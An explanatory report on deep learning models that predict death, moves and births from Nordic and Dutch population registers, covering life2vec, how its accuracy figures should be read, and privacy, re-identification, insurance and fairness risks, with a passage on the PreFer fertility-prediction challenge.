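# Predicting mortality and other outcomes from national registry life histories with deep learning: privacy, re-identification and fairness risks

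## What population registers record and how models read them

A population register is a government record of every resident of a country, which officials update as people are born, move, marry and die. In the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, statistical offices can link it to records of income, work, schooling and hospital care, which gives them a dated history of almost every resident. Governments set up these registers to collect taxes and pay benefits, and statisticians and medical researchers have used them for decades. Since 2023, researchers have also used them to train deep learning models (neural networks with many layers of calculation) that predict death, illness, births and moves for individual people. The risk these models pose to the people in the records depends on what the records contain and what a model does with them.

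### How one number joins the records

*The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort*, which describes a heart research database, explains that Danish authorities give each resident a personal number at birth or on immigration, and that every nationwide administrative register includes it. Employers report wages, hospitals record diagnoses, and municipalities record new addresses under this number. Anyone who holds all three sets of records can link them by matching the numbers.

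Matching on names and birth dates works less well than matching on a personal identification number. Bakker, van Rooijen and van Toor (2014), in *The System of social statistical datasets of Statistics Netherlands*, report that the office linked almost 100 percent of records in files that contain the citizen service number, the Dutch personal identifier. It linked 87.6 percent of hospital discharge records, which it had to match on details such as birth date, sex and address.

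Sweden introduced personal numbers in 1947, Finland in 1964 and Denmark in 1968, according to *Cohort Profile*, which describes a Scandinavian study of childhood cancer. Central population registers followed between 1964 and 1969, and in 1981 Denmark became the first country to run a census entirely from registers. *Register-based statistics in the Nordic countries* (2007), a review by Nordic statisticians for the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, gives several reasons why this worked. National statistics acts entitle the statistical office to obtain identified records from other agencies and link them. Residents have reason to keep their records correct because they need a register extract to get a passport or marry. The countries are also small, and public trust has mostly held, though Norway had a heated debate in the 1970s and Sweden has argued about registers almost continuously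 since 1970.

The Netherlands started later, with a first feasibility study by its statistical office in 1996. By 2014 the office was linking more than fifty registers. Saving money was one motive. Bakker and colleagues put the cost of the register-based census of 2001 at about 3 million euros, against an estimated 300 million for a traditional one. The linked system covers wages, benefits, education, hospital stays, vehicles and crime reports. It also stores codes for each person's parents and partner, so a person's record can be linked to those of relatives.

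Registers still omit a lot, because they contain only what some agency had a reason to record, which UNECE calls the "authorities' view of the world". They have no entry for pain that a person never reported to a doctor, for example. Norway's education register had growing gaps because immigrants did not have to report their schooling on arrival.

### What pseudonymisation hides, and what it leaves

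Researchers do not normally see personal numbers, because the statistical office first pseudonymises the data by replacing names and personal numbers with codes. Under Statistics Denmark's *Data Confidentiality Policy* (2023), the code is a serial number that carries no information and differs from project to project, so two research teams cannot match their files by code. The Dutch code, by contrast, stays the same for each person across all datasets, according to ELAN DCC's *Importing data in the external environment*, a guide for users of Dutch health data.

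Someone usually holds the key that links the codes back to personal numbers. *Neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders in females with Turner syndrome* describes how Sweden's statistical office keeps the key from researchers. For another Swedish study, *Psychiatric comorbidity and risk of premature mortality and suicide*, the agency that merged the data destroyed the key immediately afterwards.

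Even with the key destroyed, each row still describes one person, and someone who already knows a few facts about that person may recognise it. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022) still class a table of individual incomes, ages and places of residence as microdata, meaning data about single people, after the user deletes the code column. The same rules forbid users to try to identify anyone, including themselves. Researchers can measure how few facts are enough to single out one record, and the Australian Medicare release gave them an opportunity to do so.

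Pseudonymisation also protects only the research copy. The tax office and the hospital keep their own files under the real number.

### Secure research environments

The second protection is a closed computer system. Researchers from approved institutions sign a confidentiality agreement, log in remotely and analyse the records on the statistical office's machines. They may export only results. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) reports more than 1,500 active researchers and more than 700 active projects on its system.

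Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results*, every cell in an exported table must cover at least three people, and nobody may be able to work out a hidden cell from the totals. Software scans each file and warns the researcher if the content looks like microdata. Staff select files to check from those that are flagged, larger than one megabyte or impossible to scan, and they also check a random 10 percent of all transfers. The Danish Health Data Authority's rules on exporting results, *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater* (2025), set a minimum of five people per cell for health registers. The authority permanently excludes a researcher who deliberately tries to identify someone, and suspends the researcher's whole institution for three months on a first offence.

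These rules suit tables. A trained neural network consists of millions of numbers, none of which is a count of people, so a checker cannot use a minimum cell size to assess it. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that existing guidelines did not adequately cover requests to export models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presented software for assessing a model before release. It also criticised many privacy tests for measuring average risk, when a disclosure officer needs to know the risk to each record. Statistics Denmark's list of permitted file types still includes none of the usual formats for a neural network's weights.

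The closed system also limits which models researchers can use. Ananthaswamy's *The Book of Life* describes a Princeton team that could not send Dutch records to a commercial language model on outside servers, so it brought a smaller, openly available model into the Dutch environment. The computing power available within these systems is growing, though. GÉANT's *In the field stories* (2026) reports a new connection between Statistics Denmark's data service and the country's high-performance computers, with the data remaining under the agency's control.

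The third protection is legal. Statistics Denmark may receive data from the authorities but may not send personal data back for use in decisions about individuals. This rule applies the principle of purpose limitation, under which data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. CBS (2025) likewise tells its users that they can never use microdata for enforcement or administrative corrections. A legislature can make exceptions, however, and Danish law already contains two, one for a scheme that reimburses employers for training and one for early retirement. Statistics Denmark pointed out the conflict with data protection rules in both cases.

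### From table rows to a life sequence

Take an invented Danish man, Jonas. After linkage and pseudonymisation, a few of his entries might look like this:

| Source | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Population register | | Person 70412, male, born May 1979 |
| Employment records | January 2012 | Occupation 5141, income level 38 of 100, Odense |
| Hospital records | 24 February 2012 | Diagnosis S86, emergency |
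| Population register | August 2013 | Moves from Odense to Aarhus |
| Benefit records | September 2013 | Unemployment benefit, income level 21 of 100 |

Code 5141 means a barber in the international classification of occupations, and S86 means an injury to a muscle or tendon of the lower leg in the international classification of diseases. To turn the rows into a life sequence, a researcher sorts them by date and converts each item into a token (the unit a language model processes), such as MALE, BORN_1979, JOB_5141, INCOME_38, ODENSE, DIAGNOSIS_S86 or EMERGENCY. Each event also carries its date and Jonas's age at the time. The tokens include Jonas's job, leg injury and move to Aarhus, but not his person code.

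Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used artificial tokens of this kind for their Danish model, life2vec (*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, 2023). Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues instead wrote the records out in English (*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, 2025), producing sentences such as "In 2006 the person moves from Halmstad to Göteborg." They did this because agencies revise their code lists. After a Swedish revision in 2007, for example, three old telecommunications codes became one, while a single code for recycling scrap metal became four. Words are more consistent than numeric codes across such revisions, and a model already trained on ordinary text has been trained on those words.

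### How a transformer learns from the sequences

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It first replaces every token with an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random. It then adds numbers for the date and the person's age to the embedding. In the next step, called attention, the network calculates how much weight each token should give every other token in the sequence and mixes their numbers in those proportions. After several such layers, the numbers for Jonas's unemployment benefit also reflect his injury and his move.

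Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, requires many sequences but no outcome to predict. The training program hides some tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could fill each gap. Savcisens and colleagues selected 30 percent of the tokens and masked most of them. If the program hides INCOME_21 in Jonas's sequence and the network gives that token a probability of 3 percent, the program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise that probability, then moves on to the next gap. Other models predict the next event from the earlier ones. These models can also generate a continuation by adding the predicted event to the sequence and predicting again.

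To fill gaps well, the network must learn which tokens tend to occur together, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. In the Danish model, the 100 income levels began as arbitrary labels, but after training their embeddings were ordered from lowest to highest income. A transformer can also produce one embedding for a whole sequence, which condenses a person's recorded life into a single list of numbers.

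In the second stage, fine-tuning, the researcher removes the part of the network that fills gaps and adds a part that outputs one number, such as the probability that the person will move to another municipality. Training then continues on people whose outcome is known. Stark and colleagues built sequences from records of 2001 to 2013 and trained models to predict who changed municipality between 2013 and 2017. They tested the models on about 350,000 people kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training data by memorizing it. Neither stage separates causes from associations, so even if the injury raises Jonas's predicted chance of moving, it may not make anyone move.

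### Measuring whether the predictions are any good

The base rate is the share of a group to whom the outcome happens. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 people die within some period, a base rate of 2 percent, and that a model flags 50 of the 1,000 as likely to die:

| | Die | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 950 people correctly, 10 it flagged and 940 it did not, so its accuracy is 95 percent. A model that flags nobody classifies all 980 survivors correctly, so its accuracy is 98 percent. Accuracy is therefore a nearly worthless measure for rare outcomes.

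Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 10 of 50, or 20 percent. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 10 of 20, or 50 percent. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 0.29, and is high only when both are high. Flagging more people usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the choice of cut-off depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

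Precision also depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 people died, and the model flagged half of them and the same share of survivors as before, precision would rise from 20 to about 75 percent without any improvement in the model.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so it does not depend on a cut-off. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC also does not depend on how common the outcome is, so a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare.

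Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If the model gave each of the 50 flagged people a 20 percent chance of dying, it was well calibrated for them, since 10 died. If it had given each of them a 60 percent chance, its ranking and AUC could have been the same, but anyone who took the figure at face value would have overestimated the group's risk threefold.

In the Swedish test data, 13.6 percent of people moved. The best language model that Stark and colleagues tried had a precision of 42.5 percent and a recall of 58.5 percent. Per 1,000 people, it would flag about 185, of whom about 80 moved, and miss 56 other movers. Its overall accuracy is about 84 percent, lower than the 86.4 percent from predicting that nobody moves. The model has clearly learned something about who moves, but it would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

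### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to decide how much harm a register model or a data release could do. Can someone identify the people in the data, either from the rows or from the trained model? Can someone infer facts about them that are not in any record, for instance by using occupation or address as a proxy for country of birth? Which groups bear the errors, given that the 40 false alarms and 10 missed deaths in the table may not be spread evenly? And who may act on a prediction about a named person, whether a researcher, a doctor, an insurer or a benefits office? The evidence on these questions includes harms that have happened to real people, harms that researchers have produced in tests, and harms that critics have so far only argued could occur.

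## life2vec: predicting early death from Danish registers

life2vec is a transformer that predicts whether a Danish resident aged 35 to 65 will die within four years, based on eight years of work and hospital records. Germans Savcisens developed it between 2020 and 2023 as a doctoral student at the Technical University of Denmark, with colleagues from several universities and Statistics Denmark. Their paper appeared in December 2023, and newspapers soon reported that an AI could predict death with 78 percent accuracy. The model does separate people at higher and lower risk much better than age and sex alone. In an ordinary population, though, most of the people it flagged would survive, and its developers rule out using it on individuals.

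### The records and the people in them

Savcisens and colleagues combined two registers covering January 2008 to December 2015. The Labour Market Account lists each taxable income a resident receives, such as a wage, a student grant or a pension, with details of the job and employer. The National Patient Registry lists hospital contacts and the diagnoses made there, so an illness treated only by a family doctor would be missing.

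The researchers kept people aged 25 to 70 who were living in Denmark on 31 December 2015, had a consistent sex and birth date in the records, and had at least 12 income records in 2015. That left 3,252,086 people, a little over half of the roughly six million in the registers. For the death predictions, they kept only the 2,301,993 people aged 35 to 65, since younger people rarely die and older people have a high risk anyway. Because of the income rule, the results do not cover people who received neither regular wages nor regular benefits, who may well have a higher risk of early death.

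The vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, including 704 categories of diagnosis, 359 occupations, 290 industries, 100 income levels and 97 municipalities. Every life sequence begins with the person's sex, birth month, birth year and origin, which is recorded only as Denmark or elsewhere. A labour event takes three to seven tokens and a hospital event two or three. The model accepts sequences of up to 2,560 tokens. For the about 1 percent of people whose sequences were longer, the researchers dropped the oldest events.

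### Two pretraining tasks

life2vec has 8.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which makes it very small by the standards of current language models. It follows the design of BERT, a language model that uses the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. Exact attention works poorly on very long sequences, so some parts of the network compare each token only with its 38 nearest neighbours, while others use a cheaper approximation to compare tokens across the whole sequence.

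In the first pretraining task, the gap-filling described earlier, the training program hides 80 percent of the tokens it selects, replaces 10 percent with random tokens and leaves 10 percent unchanged. The network has to predict the original token in all three cases, so copying every visible token would give wrong answers for the random ones.

The second task is to classify a sequence of events as original, reversed or shuffled. In 10 percent of cases, the training program rearranges the contents of events but leaves the dates and ages in place. It reverses the whole life in half of these cases and swaps random pairs of events in the other half. In a reversed version of the invented Jonas's life, his unemployment benefit would come in January 2012 and his barber's wage in September 2013. Each event is possible on its own, so the network can detect the change only by learning how events usually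 follow one another.

The researchers also altered many training sequences at random by removing up to half of a person's events, shifting dates by up to five days, or hiding the person's sex, birth date and origin. According to the supplement to Savcisens and colleagues' paper, pretraining ran for 30 rounds of 30,000 randomly chosen sequences. Pretraining therefore used at most 900,000 of the 2.28 million people in the training set, which limits how many people's records the model could have stored.

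The embeddings are fairly stable. The team trained three copies of the model on separate sets of people and measured the distances between all pairs of tokens in each copy. The distances correlated at about 0.66 between copies, compared with roughly zero for a random arrangement. Many neighbouring tokens are sensibly related even where the official classification separates them. For example, the code for having a heart or vascular implant lies close to the codes for heart failure and chronic heart disease, which belong to a different chapter of the classification.

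### Unknown outcomes and the corrected Matthews correlation

Some people emigrated or disappeared from the registers before the four years were over, so whether they died is unknown. Counting them all as survivors would bias the model, so Savcisens and colleagues used positive-unlabelled learning. They labelled the known deaths and treated everyone else, including survivors and missing people, as unlabelled. Training then penalises the model less for giving a high risk to an unlabelled person, since that person may have died.

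The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table of predictions and outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of flagged people who die, FP the number of flagged people who survive, FN the number of unflagged people who die, and TN the number of unflagged people who survive. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. By convention, a model that flags nobody also scores 0, however high its accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, with 10 detected deaths, 40 false alarms, 10 missed deaths and 940 unflagged survivors, the MCC is 0.29. The corrected version, C-MCC, adjusts the score for the unlabelled people.

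### Results against simpler models

The team trained several other models on the same people:

| Model | Information used | C-MCC | AUL | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Full sequence | 0.413 | 0.845 | 78.8% |
| Recurrent network | Full sequence | 0.369 | 0.834 | 77.8% |
| Simple neural network | Token counts | 0.340 | 0.822 | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression | Token counts | 0.149 | 0.735 | 63.9% |
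| Life tables | Age and sex | 0.059 | 0.650 | 55.5% |
| Random guess | None | −0.005 | 0.497 | 49.6% |

The area under the lift curve (AUL) is a metric related to AUC that suits data with unknown outcomes, and the researchers interpret it in much the same way. A recurrent network is an older type of neural network that processes events one after another. Token counts record how often each token occurs in a year but not the order of events within that year.

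life2vec has the best score in every column, but its lead over the recurrent network is modest. Savcisens and colleagues put the improvement in C-MCC at 11 percent. In ranking people by risk, the two models are almost equal, at 0.845 and 0.834. The largest jump in the table is between logistic regression and the simple neural network, which use the same counts. A logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each token, whereas a neural network can also learn combinations, such as a diagnosis that matters more at a low income. Most of the gain over the weaker methods therefore seems to come from such combinations and from the data, with the transformer adding a smaller amount.

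The life-table result also needs some caution, because 0.059 is not a fair estimate of how well existing methods predict death. The baseline is a logistic regression on only age and sex, and age explains less within the narrow age range studied. Insurers usually ask applicants about their health as well.

The team also fine-tuned the model to predict who would emigrate. Its C-MCC was 0.168, against 0.144 for the recurrent network. Its balanced accuracy of 73 percent looks much better because emigration is rare. The published scores imply that only about 7 percent of the people it flagged left the country.

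A third task was to predict personality. The researchers used survey data from 9,794 people to predict answers to ten questions about extraversion, each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They tested the model on 1,417 people and scored it with Cohen's quadratic kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. All ten scores were below 0.25. life2vec was significantly better than the recurrent network on four questions, but it was not significantly better than guessing on a question about making friends in a new place.

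Savcisens and colleagues write in their abstract that life2vec beats the state of the art "by a wide margin" on outcomes that include personality, but the personality results do not support that wording. The results do show a faint signal about things that no register records. For example, one of the four items on which the model did best was "I sometimes feel that I am a worthless person".

### Inferring health risk from labour records

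To find out which records mattered, the team trained the model again from scratch on parts of the data. Savcisens and colleagues report these results for predicting death:

| Records used | C-MCC | AUL |
|---|---|---|
| All labour and hospital records | 0.413 | 0.845 |
| Reduced labour records and hospital records | 0.375 | 0.837 |
| All labour records, no hospital records | 0.319 | 0.809 |
| Reduced labour records, no hospital records | 0.278 | 0.782 |

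Without hospital records, the model keeps about three quarters of its C-MCC, partly because labour records contain some health information, including a code for sick leave. The reduced version omits occupation, industry, sector and employment status, which should also remove the sick-leave code. This leaves mainly income, tax bracket and municipality, along with age, sex and origin, but the score is still 0.278, compared with 0.059 for age and sex alone.

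Leaving medical records out of a dataset therefore does not remove all information about health. An organisation with only payroll or tax data could rank people by their risk of early death if it also had enough death records to train a model. The ranking would not reveal whether a person had an illness, or which one.

The researchers also tested which traits raise or lower the predictions. For each trait, such as having a managerial job, they found the direction that best separated the embeddings of whole life sequences for people with the trait from those for people without it. They then calculated how the prediction changed when an embedding shifted in that direction. A score near 1 means that the shift raises the predicted chance of the outcome. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen groups.

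| Trait | Sensitivity, death | Sensitivity, survival |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Machine operator | 0.955 | 0.128 |
| Skilled worker | 0.946 | 0.171 |
| Mental or behavioural diagnosis | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| Infectious or parasitic diagnosis | 0.499 | 0.328 |
| High income | 0.407 | 0.838 |
| Managerial position | 0.320 | 0.795 |
| Random groups | 0.375 | 0.567 |

Being male or doing manual work shifts the prediction towards death, while a high income or a managerial job shifts it towards survival. The two manual occupations score higher than a psychiatric diagnosis, which fits the results obtained without hospital records, since occupation can act as a proxy for health. The scores reflect associations and do not show that operating a machine shortens life, because people in the same job also tend to have similar incomes, schooling and habits such as smoking.

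### What "78 percent accurate" means

The figure in the headlines is balanced accuracy, the average of recall (also called sensitivity) and specificity (the share of survivors the model does not flag). Random guessing scores 50 percent, and so does a model that predicts survival for everyone, because it is right about all survivors and wrong about all deaths.

Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind the model, explained this in a Q&A six days after publication. More than 95 percent of the age group survive the four years, so always predicting survival would give an ordinary accuracy above 95 percent. The lab therefore reported accuracy as if the test data had contained 50,000 deaths and 50,000 survivors. The actual test data included about 345,000 people aged 35 to 65, of whom at most about 17,000 died, so the balance must come from weighting deaths and survivors equally in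 the calculation.

Applied to a population in which few people die, the same model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 78.8 percent and that 1.5 percent of people die within four years. These inputs are illustrative: the 1.5 percent is not an official Danish rate, and the paper does not report the two shares separately. Among 100,000 people, the result would be:

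| | Die | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,182 | 20,882 | 22,064 |
| Not flagged | 318 | 77,618 | 77,936 |
| Total | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 |

Only about 5 percent of the people the model flags die, but that is more than three times the average risk. Among those not flagged, the risk is 0.4 percent. A health service could use such a ranking to decide whom to invite to a free check-up, where a false alarm does little harm. An insurer that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away almost 21,000 people who were going to survive.

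The published scores allow a closer estimate. A random guess flags half of all people, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision equals the share of deaths in the sample. Savcisens and colleagues report an F1 of 0.132 for random guessing, which corresponds to a death share of about 7.6 percent. With that share, a sensitivity of about 69 percent and a specificity of about 88 percent reproduce life2vec's balanced accuracy, F1 and C-MCC. The model therefore probably misses more deaths and raises fewer false alarms than the illustration assumes. Most of the people it flags would survive under either set of inputs. If 1.5 percent of people died, about 8 percent of those flagged would be among them. If 5 percent died, the upper limit that Social Complexity Lab gives, about 24 percent would be, or 16 percent with the illustrative inputs.

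A death share of 7.6 percent is higher than the team's figure for the age group. Either the test sample contained extra deaths or the correction for unknown outcomes raised the share. The supplement describes the sample as a "semi-random subsample" of 100,000 people but does not explain how the researchers drew it. In their June 2023 preprint, Savcisens and colleagues reported the same scores, to the third decimal, for a random subsample of 20,000 people, whose age range they gave as 30 to 55 in one place and 35 to 55 in another. Two different samples are unlikely to give identical scores, so the preprint's description is probably a mistake. Testing on the full test set would have avoided this uncertainty, because its death rate is the one a user of the model would face.

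The model's percentages also can't be read as real risks, because the researchers resampled the fine-tuning data until deaths and survivors were about equally common. The supplement includes part of the record of a survivor to whom the model gave a 23 percent probability of early death. Sick leave had raised the figure and an outpatient visit had lowered it. If the model were perfectly calibrated for a half-and-half sample, 23 percent would correspond to a risk of about 0.5 percent in a population where 1.5 percent die. That would be well below average, though anyone shown the raw number would probably be alarmed.

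### Uneven errors and the developers' restrictions

Savcisens and colleagues published a model card, a standard form on which developers describe a model's intended uses and known weaknesses. The card lists "None" under "fairness constraints", meaning that they did nothing in training to make the model's errors similar across groups.

The model's errors differ between groups. C-MCC is lower for older people than for younger ones, which is a little surprising because deaths are more common among older people, and MCC tends to rise with the base rate when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model does better for people with more hospital events, so someone who avoids doctors gets a less reliable prediction. The total length of the sequence makes little difference. Men and women have similar scores overall, with women slightly ahead in the published paper.

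The model card also reports a large difference in C-MCC between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere. It suggests that the unequal size of the two groups may be the cause, but other explanations are possible. Immigrants who arrived after 2008 have shorter Danish histories, and the single token for foreign origin does not distinguish a Swedish engineer from a Syrian refugee. If the two groups have different death rates, that could also explain part of the gap, because C-MCC depends on how common deaths are. C-MCC combines false alarms and missed deaths in one number, so it cannot show which error is more common in the group with the lower score. The distinction matters because a false alarm could lead an insurer to refuse someone a policy, while a missed death could mean that nobody offered help.

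Recall also falls over time. The latest record is from 2015 and, as expected, the model detects a larger share of the deaths in 2016 than of those in 2019. Some deaths probably can't be predicted from registers, however soon they follow the last record. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although the model had placed them at very low risk. Two had accidents, two had cancer (of the brain and the cervix), and one had a heart attack.

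The developers restrict the model's use to research. According to the model card, it should not be used to judge specific individuals, and public bodies and companies should not deploy it. The intended users are academics based in Denmark and staff of Statistics Denmark. According to the paper, the rules on statistical data prohibit automated decisions about individuals, profiling, and any attempt to extract personal records that the model may have memorised. Savcisens and colleagues write that the model would need an audit for fairness and explainability before anyone used it even to inform general policy.

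These restrictions are hard to reconcile with some hoped-for uses of the method. The paper's abstract mentions "personalized interventions", which require a prediction about a particular person. Sune Lehmann, the senior researcher on the project, told Northeastern Global News that he would not want people to receive a text message about their cancer risk, but that a doctor could use such information to guide a patient. Tina Eliassi-Rad, another researcher on the project, also thought health care was a suitable field because someone there can be held accountable. Both were describing a future use, which neither life2vec's test results nor its legal basis would support today.

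Social Complexity Lab says that nobody should ever use the work for insurance. Insurance works because people who do not know who will fall ill pay into a common pool. If an insurer could tell in advance, it could charge the likely patients more or turn them away, and the pool would no longer protect the people who need it. This argument does not depend on the model's errors, since a more accurate model would do more damage to the pool. The group is less sure about other uses, such as identifying children who may struggle at school in order to help them, and calls for public debate.

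### Press reports, fake calculators and later work

life2vec needs years of register data and estimates only whether someone will die within a four-year period, but much of the coverage misdescribed it. The Jerusalem Post's *AI 'death calculator' can predict when you die* wrongly presented it as a chatbot that could predict the date of a person's death from four data points. Scientific American was more careful, and in one of its conversations about the model, a journalist pointed out that assuming every younger adult will live through the year is already right most of the time.

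The publicity also attracted impostors. In its answers, Social Complexity Lab warned about social media accounts using the life2vec name and said that websites claiming to run the model were fraudulent, naming one "death calculator". Nobody outside Statistics Denmark's closed system can run the real model. Government Technology's *Does AI know when you will die* reported that several fake services had appeared and that people were falling for them. Black Dot Research's fact-check, *Can a new AI accurately predict human deaths?*, found that some articles about the study were promoting a web-based calculator. None of these sources gives a number of victims or describes what they lost. This deception is the only actual harm connected with life2vec that the coverage documents. The harms from false alarms, insurance decisions or unequal errors are still arguments about what could happen if someone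 used the model.

Savcisens described life2vec at length in his doctoral thesis, *Life trajectories as symbolic language* (2023). *life2vec-light* (Savcisens, 2024) provides a simplified version of the code with synthetic data, so that others can study the method without access to anyone's records. The team has not released the trained model. It said in 2023 that it wanted to share the model with more researchers, but first had to investigate whether the model could leak personal data.

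Lehmann (2025) complained in his lecture slides, *life2vec*, that "nobody understood what was great about the paper". To him, the interesting result is the map of how jobs, places, incomes and illnesses relate to each other, and predicting death was mainly a well-studied way to test the map. That is a reasonable account of the research aim, but the same map allows a model to infer health risk from a person's job and income.

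Later models need less data. *LifeSentence* (2026) combines a large language model with panel data that follow about 65,000 people over time, and it outperforms traditional models across 18 tasks. Users can prompt it in ordinary language to generate all the events in a person's life until retirement. The restrictions on life2vec come largely from Statistics Denmark's control over the registers and would not automatically apply to a model trained on a survey or a company's own files.

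## The Dutch fertility challenge: how far individual lives can be predicted

PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) was a 2024 competition in which researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The organisers gave them register data on almost six million people and, separately, a much smaller survey. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report that the best register model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but only 55 percent of those it flagged had one. The best survey model did at least as well. This matters for privacy because the accuracy gained from everyone's records is part of the case for training a model on them.

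### The Fragile Families Challenge

In the Fragile Families Challenge, an earlier American competition, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's job loss. They used data collected up to age 9 by a study that had followed more than 4,000 families since the birth of a child around 2000, with over 12,000 variables on each child. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables, according to results published in 2020.

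Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the exercise in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, with 484 outcomes and up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure typically did little better than a very simple one. These results are provisional because the team has so far used only half of the families and is keeping the rest for a final check.

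The data might have covered too few people, or they might have lacked the facts that matter. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out. According to Ananthaswamy, they hoped to discover what helped some children do better at school than the model predicted, and found no such factor. They did work out a way to divide the error:

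average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

The irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. A model must give them all the same prediction, so it will be wrong about some of them however many people it learns from. A new kind of record can reduce this error by separating people who previously looked the same. The learning error comes from estimating the average outcome for such people, and it shrinks as the training data grow. Four thousand families were too few to show which error was larger. With the Dutch registers, researchers could vary the number of people a model learned from between about a thousand and four million.

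### The task and the two datasets

Each PreFer team had to predict whether a person would have at least one new biological or adopted child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 or earlier. The registers covered 5,878,530 people and included data on their partners, households, income, wealth, jobs, education and addresses. They also listed each person's relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out prescriptions, treatments and health care costs because they considered them too sensitive.

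The organizers assigned 70 percent of people to the training set and withheld the outcomes of the rest. They kept members of a household in the same set, since otherwise a model could have learned a father's outcome from the mother's. The final test covered about a million people.

The survey data came from the LISS panel, a representative group of Dutch households whose members regularly answer questions about subjects such as health, values, relationships and plans for children. Many members had left the panel, so the organisers knew the outcomes of only 987 people for training and 395 for testing. In the survey phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models. Twelve teams then worked with the register data and produced 11 working models.

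### Main results

The same team, Stork Oracle, won both phases with gradient-boosted decision trees. This established method builds many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. Sivak and colleagues compared the winners with simple baselines:

| Data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Demographic baseline | 49% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
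| Registers | Best model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Survey | Demographic baseline | 39% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Survey | Stated plans for children | 76% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Survey | Best model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Out of 1,000 people in the registers, 150 had a child. The best model would predict a child for about 175 people, of whom 96 had one and 79 did not, and it would miss the other 54 people who had a child. It was 87 percent accurate overall, compared with 85 percent for predicting that nobody has a child.

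The demographic baseline is a logistic regression on age, sex, education, partnership status and existing children. Its F1 on the registers is a third of the winner's, but this exaggerates the difference between the models. The baseline predicts a child only when the probability is above 50 percent, whereas the winning team chose the cut-off that maximised F1. Predicting a child for every resident would give an F1 of 0.26, higher than the baseline's. AUC, which needs no cut-off, is 0.79 for the baseline and 0.89 for the winner. The basic demographic variables therefore account for much of the ability to rank people by their likelihood of having a child, and the other register variables add a useful but smaller amount.

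In the survey, only 38 percent of the submitted models beat a single variable that combined whether people expected to have more children and how soon. When the organisers removed the questions about plans from the winning survey model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65, so the other answers could not replace them.

### Comparing groups with different base rates

The survey's higher F1 score, 0.76 against 0.59 for the register data, may partly reflect a higher base rate. F1 depends on the base rate, as precision does, and 22 percent of the survey group had a child, compared with 15 percent of the register group. The rates differed because of missing answers: the organisers could count people who reported a birth before leaving the panel as parents, but had to exclude those who left without reporting one, because they might still have had a child later.

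F1 depends partly on how common the outcome is. If 220 people in 1,000 had a child instead of 150, and the best register model kept the same recall and false alarm rate, it would find 141 parents and raise about 72 false alarms. Its F1 would rise from 0.59 to about 0.65 only because more people had children. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out a similar problem with the Fragile Families outcomes, whose scores are hard to compare because 23 percent of caregivers had job training but only 6 percent of families faced eviction.

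Sivak and colleagues corrected for this by first using the registers to fill in missing survey outcomes, which lowered the base rate in the training data to 15 percent. The retrained model had an F1 of 0.68. When they also removed parents from the test group until its base rate was 15 percent, F1 fell to 0.63, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.69 that includes the register model's 0.59. The two winning models also had the same AUC.

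The fairest comparison tests both models on the same people. On the survey test group, the survey model had a lower average squared error (0.09) than the register model (0.12), even though the register model had trained on about 4,000 times as many people. The survey model may have had a small advantage because it had trained on members of the same panel.

### Books of life and Cruijff

Two teams tested whether a model predicts better from whole life histories than from a table of variables. One team trained a transformer similar to life2vec from scratch on about 19 million life sequences, which included events in the lives of parents and partners. The model reached an F1 of 0.57.

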